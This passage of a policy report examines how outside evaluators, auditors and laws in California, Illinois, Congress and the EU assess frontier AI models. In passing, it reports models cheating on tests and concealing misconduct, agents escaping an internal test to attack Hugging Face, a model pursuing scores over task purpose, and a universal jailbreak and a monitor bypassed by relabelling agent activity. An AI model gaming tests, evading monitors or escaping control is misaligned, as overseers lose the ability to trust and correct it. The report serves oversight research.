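| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Result under the invented limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
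| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably | Fail |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, and only the scoring rule differs.

Each rule can be defended. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, measures what the model achieves by permitted means. But a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule can underestimate the model's ability. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do, but a regulator worried about hacking might prefer this rule because finding hidden answers is a related skill. Leaving the attempts out, the seemingly neutral rule, removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Those tasks reveal most about whether the horizon is 40 hours or 400, so the range in the middle row is very wide.

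The regulator would also need a rule for uncertainty, as in the Heron 2 example. If a model fails only when the whole range of its estimate is above the limit, GPT-5.6 Sol passes on the 71-hour estimate too, because that range starts at 13 hours. If the whole range must be below the limit for a model to pass, even the 11.3-hour estimate is borderline.

METR could publish all three figures and add that it considered none of them a robust measurement. A certifier would have had to choose one, preferably before running the test. If METR had been the certifier and had not decided in advance how to choose, it would have known which choice would let the model pass.

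The choice of rule makes a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol than it did for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six once METR removed the successes that came from exploiting the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest.

METR did not trust its own figures, so it based its conclusion about the Critical threshold partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Anyone who cites that conclusion as outside confirmation is therefore relying partly on OpenAI's own results.

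### The UK institute's cyber evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator and has no legal power to approve or block a model. A developer can release a model despite a bad result from the institute, so a certificate from the institute would matter only to the extent that developers and customers chose to rely on it.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.5, the institute tested whether attackers could get past the model's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI supplied malicious requests that the model should refuse, and the institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They found one and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that applied the trick automatically and kept it in place through long exchanges. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited material across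 the requests the company had supplied.

This account is credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own safeguards. But OpenAI wrote part of the test by choosing the requests, and a certifier could not allow that without checking whether those requests covered the most important attacks. The certifier would also have to decide how much effort a safeguard should withstand. A government team of experts will probably break through almost any filter eventually, so a rule that rejects any model with a known jailbreak might reject every model.

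The amount of computing matters as much when the institute measures hacking ability. It tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into step by step. When the institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. Suppose a model passes only if it completes no more than 20 steps, and it completes 14 with the smaller budget. A 59 per cent improvement would take it to 22, and it would fail. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call the result a lower bound in such cases, but a certifier could not use a lower bound to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

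### ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's current benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize first gave the games to about 500 members of the public, who between them could solve every one. It compares the number of actions a model needs with the human median. To make it harder for developers to train models on the answers, ARC Prize reports record scores only on its semi-private and private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

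ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the model on the same semi-private games in September 2026. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7 per cent at best with this harness. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use memory features that its own developer designed, which for Astra meant preserving its hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long histories. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with these features, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

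The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning off. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent at the highest setting, 17.5 per cent at the low setting and, oddly, 35.2 per cent with reasoning off.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI used its own harness, which had the same two features that the adapter later gave Astra. Whether or not the objection prompted ARC Prize to report a second score, it was reasonable, since customers can use those features too. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them. A certifier could consider the same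 objection but would then have to say which harness counts.

Which harness a requirement should specify depends on its purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's tools. A test that enforces a limit on a dangerous ability should use the stronger harness, because an attacker would use the best tools available. OpenAI recommends this for capability tests in general. The stronger harness raises its models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, but it would also make it harder for them to stay under a limit on a dangerous ability.

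ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often has neither. It does think a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra, at 62.7 per cent, has not done. ARC Prize is declining to endorse one claim about one model, and it takes no position there on whether anyone should certify models. It did not design the games to show whether a model is safe to release.

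### What a finding without a certificate leaves open

When outside evaluators do not certify models, the developer decides whether to release them. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations can inform repeated rounds of testing and fixing before developers make that decision. Anthropic has said it will keep training and releasing models while outside evaluators work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

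Evaluators have good reasons to offer only findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to show that a result means much outside the test. Legal certificates might also make evaluations worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

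But an evaluator can't control how others interpret its findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, expects outside assessments to help confirm safety claims and build confidence in them. A developer can truthfully announce that METR tested its model and found it below the critical threshold. Many readers will take that as approval without reading the footnote in which METR asks them not to.

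Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show how quickly a qualification gets lost, even when the evaluator states it clearly. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Astra's score came from the adapter, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

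A certificate would also have to state its scope, and people could ignore that too. But a certifier can withdraw a certificate when a developer misuses it, while METR and ARC Prize can only issue a correction.

### Evaluators inside the companies

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model that behaved better in tests could worry METR more, because it might only have learnt to avoid detection. A certifier that set a pass mark for good behaviour would risk rewarding such a model. METR argues that testing a model before release cannot rule out this kind of evasion, and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

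*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators could get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as a developer's own employees who assess risk. In an embedded assessment, the evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so anyone could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting to relabel an agent's activity. METR said some of the weaknesses it found would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

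METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, investigating how its agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

A rule that required a certificate only before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents attacked during OpenAI's own testing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine models meant only for internal use, and that they test versions saved during training as well as the finished model.

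They could also validate the developer's tests. Anthropic's model Hacker-Opus pursued high scores rather than the purpose of its tasks, and it was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated tests still found nothing seriously wrong with it.

Charnock and colleagues want this work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board and, in time, to a government body if the board failed to act. The developer would publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt, so it could reject one and carry on. Embedded evaluators would know far more about a model than METR did about GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would still not decide whether it passes.

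### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise soon afterwards. On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as a partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so it is not presenting the arrangement as certification.

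The two companies were already doing other business together. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that Accenture would set up a group devoted to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use them. Accenture therefore profits when its clients use Claude, and a damaging evaluation could lose it sales as well as Anthropic as a client.

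The public letter mentioned earlier asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, and Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, as described in 2025, is hard to reconcile with that. In Accenture's favour, it knows how businesses use these models and will also work for other developers. Anthropic plans to add more evaluators, but this would help only if some of them have no other significant business with Anthropic.

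More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed the letter. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want evaluators to have full editorial control, to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and to receive the same access as a developer's own safety staff. They also want each developer to admit several evaluation groups, which would let the groups check one another and make it harder for a company to punish a critic by excluding it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they were careful because they wanted to be let back in.

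Evaluators have also begun to write standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, planned to release AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, at its public launch (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). Charnock and colleagues report that the forum has since set out minimum conditions for embedded assessments. Evaluators are well placed to write such rules because they know where developers tend to restrict them. But they have a stake in how strict the rules on their own independence are, and someone else should judge whether a particular evaluator meets those rules. Some US states are starting to designate evaluators under their own rules.

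### Who controls the report

In September, Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the negotiations as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

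Both companies disputed this description. Anthropic said that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods and conclusions, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Details of how a model learnt to hack, for example, would interest competitors as well as the public. Even a fair rule on redactions will therefore sometimes remove the information readers most need.

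Developers can also influence a report without removing anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it, according to Reuters. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they wrote and edited the report. Two months earlier, METR had cited the unchanged tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol report as evidence that OpenAI's review had been harmless.

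Anthropic gave METR better terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, CNA reported. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted material. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest access tier and needs approval to publish.

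In October, while OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors, it dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would hamper embedded evaluators, who depend on what staff will tell them. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews, and the letter's signatories want protection from retaliation.

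In its report of 5 November on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had unusually good access, interviewing staff and analysing internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. Even so, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

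Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He added that the project had begun before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. His argument is plausible, but outsiders can't assess it because Anthropic removed the evidence for it.

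The report also raised the threshold question again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi on AI that improves itself, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra. She wrote that, from her reading of the report, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Her view has no more formal force than METR's judgement in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

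## California's audit laws and other US verification schemes

When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, no US state regulated who could make such a judgement. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that began to change this. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

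Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry could not simply "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Industry can still do so under the new laws, because neither requires developers to hire an auditor or models to pass a test.

### What counts as an audit

AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits", which the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. For example, an existing California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An audit of whether a developer has working procedures for following its framework would be covered. A study that measures how well a model can hack, without checking legal compliance, probably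 would not be. Much of METR's work may therefore fall outside AB 1405.

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered audits. They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and keep their evidence for at least ten years. Their report must describe what they examined, what they found, how the company could fix any deficiencies, and what they could not assess. The auditor also signs a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, but this does not certify that the model is safe. The report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

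To register, an auditor mostly has to supply information. If it claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid, it must explain the basis for those claims. This is a weak requirement for validation, because the auditor may redact trade secrets from the document containing the explanation, and an auditor that makes no such claims has nothing to explain.

Becoming an IVO is harder. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify suitable metrics, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The law keeps the issuer-pays arrangement by letting an IVO charge those companies reasonable market rates, but it bans the most blatant abuse, payment that depends on the IVO's findings.

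The two laws leave the state to decide whether an organisation that only tests models for dangerous abilities can become an IVO. SB 813 defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But it also states that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register.

### Who holds each role

The Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, holds most of the official roles. It writes the criteria for IVOs, designates them, and can suspend or end a designation. It also registers auditors and can remove them. Before it settles the criteria, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may also consult auditors and IVOs, so organisations seeking designation can help shape the criteria.

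Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the agency does not write tests of its own. The agency could reject an applicant whose methods look poor, but SB 813 does not direct it to validate them or to choose a common set. An IVO can therefore write the tests as well as run them.

Neither law sets a pass mark. In a covered audit, the requirement comes from the relevant state law. In a broader risk assessment, the IVO must decide what level of risk is acceptable, accept the developer's threshold, or report its findings without a verdict. The developer decides whether to commission an assessment and whether to release the model.

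An IVO's finding is not a certificate in the full sense, because the model may not have had to meet any stated requirement. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. Customers may still take an assessment by a state-designated body as approval.

The main legal effect of an audit comes when someone sues over harm from an AI system. An audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a developer that received a list of deficiencies and ignored it. Both possibilities give a developer a reason to prefer an auditor that finds little wrong.

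### May an auditor use a benchmark it wrote?

AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from conducting any covered audit that would require it to evaluate its own work. The ban applies to any system, process, control or assessment that the auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". Whether the ban covers a benchmark depends on who the auditor wrote the benchmark for and what the audit examines.

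Suppose a hypothetical auditor, Larkspur, uses a charitable grant to write a benchmark of hacking requests, then later uses it to check whether a developer's filters work as state law requires. This appears to be legal because Larkspur is evaluating the filters and did not write the benchmark for the developer. SB 813 supports this reading, since it has prospective IVOs propose their own benchmarks and does not exclude ones they wrote.

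Suppose the developer had paid Larkspur to write the benchmark and used it to decide when a model was ready for release. Larkspur could not then audit whether those release checks were adequate, because it had designed part of them.

A third case is less clear. Larkspur publishes its benchmark, and the developer uses it for release checks without paying or consulting Larkspur. If Larkspur audited those checks, it would be judging its own benchmark, though it did not write the benchmark for this developer. Whether the ban applies depends on whether "for the auditee" limits the whole ban or only the examples after "including". The agency can adopt further standards of independence, so it could settle the question before a court has to.

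The ban is aimed at consultants who design a company's controls and then audit them. If it had applied to California's bar exam, it would have stopped ACS from analysing its own questions. It does much less to address an author's pride in its own test. In the first case, that pride could still make Larkspur slow to look for flaws in its benchmark.

AB 1405 also bars an auditor from assigning someone to an audit if, during the previous 12 months, that person worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the matter under audit. This waiting period does not apply to former employees from unrelated teams.

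The rule is looser for staff who move from an auditor to the company it audits. They may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit, but they may do so the day after they finish. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. A longer wait would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, though it might discourage people from joining a profession that already has few qualified members.

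Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules if they comply with the accounting profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. An accounting firm and a specialist AI evaluator could therefore do the same audit under different rules.

### How SB 813 lost its standards commission

SB 813 changed several times before Newsom signed it. Under an early version recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would have both written requirements, subject to minimum rules from the Attorney General, and certified models against them. It would have withdrawn certificates from models that failed to meet those requirements. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the developer of a certified model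 would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

The June 2026 version of the bill separated writing standards from checking systems against them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member state commission that would have written two levels of standards for auditors and IVOs to apply. The minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, while the advanced standard would have identified systems that went well beyond the minimum and followed emerging best practice. The commission would have included two people from AI businesses, an academic, representatives of workers and civil society, an accountant and the Attorney General.

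In EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, the two legislators compared the plan to electrical standards and LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the same division of labour and told the committee that serious safety regimes divide roles this way.

The division of roles would have been incomplete. One of the commission's criteria was whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose, its likely misuses and the severity of possible harm. An assessor would need specific tests to apply that criterion to a model. Unless the commission had also written those tests, each IVO would have had to choose or write its own, and its choice could have decided the result.

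The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. It argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport, and that established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation. That complaint was fair, because a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid once courts and customers rely on it.

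The first complaint was only partly right, because the bill told the commission to start from existing standards and convene working groups. Its members would not have had to do everything themselves. The Chamber's alternative could be too slow. By the Chamber's own account, standards organisations develop consensus over many years, and a frontier model may be out of date within months.

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that each state was devising its own scheme. It said a proposal for IVOs in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut (SB 5) rested on different assumptions. Developers could then face conflicting definitions of best practice. This objection applies mainly to standards for models. If states differ only in how they designate IVOs, most of the extra paperwork falls on the IVOs.

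Lawmakers had removed the commission and both levels of standards by the time the Senate approved the final version on 30 August.

| Role | Early version | June 2026 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for models | Private certifying body, under the Attorney General's minimum rules | State commission | No new requirements |
| Choice of tests | Private certifying body | Auditors and IVOs, under the commission's standards | Each auditor or IVO |
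| Designation | Attorney General | Business and Consumer Services Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Formal result | Certificate | Audit against a state standard | Audit or risk assessment |
| Effect in a lawsuit | Presumption of reasonable care | Relevant evidence, under an amendment in July | Relevant evidence |
| Release decision | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The law still has the working groups, the rules on expertise and conflicts of interest, and the provision on lawsuits. That provision refers to an audit that follows a standard "identified under this chapter", but the law no longer directs anyone to write such a standard. It does require the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs. A court may have to decide whether one of those standards counts, even if the agency consulted it only to judge auditors and not models.

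### The executive order and the experts' report

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and the order moved that deadline to 1 May 2027. It also moved the main work on the auditor registry from January 2029 to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Auditors still do not have to register until 2029.

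The order also asked for advice on stricter laws. One idea was to place IVOs inside frontier developers' offices, much as METR now works at Anthropic. Another, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, was to verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments under standards that an IVO considered adequate. That would have let the IVO judge both the standard and whether the developer had met it.

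The expert advisers' 85-page report, published on 18 November, proposed a larger role for the state. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that the companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three academics: Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

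CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The experts also want California to consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing the month before that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Random assignment would remove much of that pressure, but not all of it if the developer still controlled what the auditor could see.

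The report would restore much of the division in the June version of SB 813 and make testing compulsory. It would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, which no version of SB 813 allowed. The experts propose a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. The state would then earn more when companies bought more auditing, whether or not they passed.

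Baseline standards would not settle who writes the tests. Suppose the state forbids the release of a model that substantially helps an amateur make a dangerous virus. One IVO might test this with written questions and another by watching amateurs work in a laboratory. The same model could fail the first test and pass the second, and the state would have to decide which result counted. The state could avoid this by specifying the method, but it would then need many of the specialists that the California Chamber of Commerce said a small commission would lack.

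The recommendations need new legislation, which lawmakers could propose from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. In the statement CalMatters quoted, he did not promise the same for state standards or the assignment of auditors.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois lawmakers chose compulsory audits without IVOs. Their bill, SB 315, passed the legislature in May 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and discloses any conflicts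 of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

The developer writes much of the standard in this scheme. The law requires it to write and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test it promised, even if those tests were too easy. The framework must cover subjects such as cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, but a developer can cover a subject without setting a sensible limit for it.

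The Illinois arrangement reduces a danger in California's law, that an auditor could change the requirement after seeing the result, because an Illinois auditor checks a commitment the developer has already published. But California's IVOs have more freedom to ask whether the developer's own tests are any good.

### The federal bills and CAISI's two jobs

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal scheme that uses IVOs, on 4 June 2026. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), dated 22 July, also provides for IVOs. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer therefore could not avoid the law by training a model to just below the limit and improving it afterwards.

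Under the June draft, a large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer had complied with the Act and whether its safety framework was adequate. Illinois leaves out the second check. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted documents and access to staff.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, would license the IVOs. It would set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their results and refer cases to the Attorney General. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, adds that if an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

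CAISI would also develop guidelines and voluntary standards and evaluate models itself, so it would both write tests and decide who else may work as an evaluator. This conflict is milder than if CAISI certified models against its own test, because IVOs would make the findings about each developer. NIST has more power over encryption products because it also makes the final decision.

CAISI could still treat IVOs unfairly. Suppose it publishes a test for biological risk, and an IVO reports that a model passes this test but fails the IVO's own harder test. The IVO has implied that CAISI's test is too weak, and CAISI both reviews the report and controls the IVO's licence. Other IVOs might decide it is safer to use CAISI's test and not criticise it. The draft gives them some protection because it allows CAISI to discipline an IVO for failing to comply with the Act, and criticising CAISI's test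 is not a failure to comply. Putting licensing in a separate office from test development would protect them further.

Congress could instead have CAISI examine every frontier model. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, presents this as a straightforward alternative to IVOs, with CAISI screening models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. A new private industry would take time to build, and its customers would be those same few developers.

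The government route depends on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a framework under which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. This rule would prevent a queue like the one at NIST, where understaffing keeps products waiting, but if CAISI were understaffed, developers could release models it had not examined.

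Neither route sets a pass mark. In a June essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test powerful models for four kinds of risk, and that the authorities block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards. The policy framework Anthropic published alongside the essay was more modest. It asked evaluators to publish a review of the developer's risk report and say whether they agreed with it. Such a review can inform a decision to block a model, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

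### Would rival methods adapt faster?

Supporters of IVOs argue that governments should not choose one test yet. The Washington Examiner article explains the preference for private verifiers over a better-funded CAISI by saying that "the tests don't exist yet". A regulator that had to pick one method now would probably pick a poor one and then need a slow official process to replace it. Several IVOs could try different methods at once and drop those that failed. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the June version of SB 813, wanted the state to set the outcomes and accredited experts to verify them, which would let the methods change while the goals stayed the same.

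Recent benchmarks support part of this argument. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation five months later, much faster than most legislatures could have acted. If a law had required that benchmark, developers might have had to keep using it long after its faults were known.

But changing methods quickly is useful only if the new ones are better, and that may be hard to tell. Unlike faulty accounting software, which a company soon notices, an IVO's test that misses a catastrophic danger may look successful for years because the catastrophe has not happened. Developers can more easily see what an IVO charges, how long it takes and how often it reports problems, so competition could improve those things from their point of view without improving the tests. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom accepts that what verification should look like is still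 an open and harder question. Fathom has no reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since it sponsored SB 813 and has promoted IVOs for two years.

The government could find out which methods work by giving IVOs models with planted faults. An IVO that missed the faults would have to improve or lose its licence. This would keep the variety of methods that supporters want and give IVOs a reason to compete on accuracy. The tests would need a body with enough expertise to plant realistic faults, and CAISI is an obvious candidate.

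California's SB 813 does not require an IVO to get the agency's approval before changing a benchmark. The IVO must report changes to its application, which includes its proposed benchmarks, only once a year. An IVO could see a client's poor result, decide in good faith that some of the questions were unfair, replace them and test the model again. The agency might learn of the new benchmark months later and be unable to tell why the IVO changed it. The agency could prevent this in the criteria due in May 2027 by requiring IVOs to record their methods before each assessment and to report every result, including those from tests they later abandon.

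## The EU AI Act

California's new laws regulate auditors but set no standard for models. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI itself and backs them with fines. It assigns evaluation roles in two nearly opposite ways. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, it divides them among standards bodies, national authorities, outside assessors and the companies that make the systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, write a test, run it and restrict a model based on the result.

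The Act calls a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market a "provider".

| Role | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed requirements | European standards bodies | A voluntary code of practice |
| Test author | Provider; a notified body can add tests | Provider for its own tests; the Commission and its contractors for official ones |
| Test runner | Provider or notified body | Provider; the Commission or experts it appoints |
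| Pass mark | Provider, guided by the standards | None in the Act |
| Certification | Notified body for some systems; the provider's own declaration for the rest | None |
| Designation | National authorities | The Commission chooses its own experts |
| Release decision | Provider, once it has met the requirements | Provider, though the Commission can restrict the model |

### How a high-risk system reaches the market

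The Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The detail is supposed to come from *harmonised standards*, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. JTC 21, a joint committee of two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for AI. Under Article 40, once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method but must then show that it is good enough.

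*Notified bodies* are the outside assessors. A national authority checks that an applicant is competent and independent, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The authority may notify only bodies that satisfy Article 31, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*.

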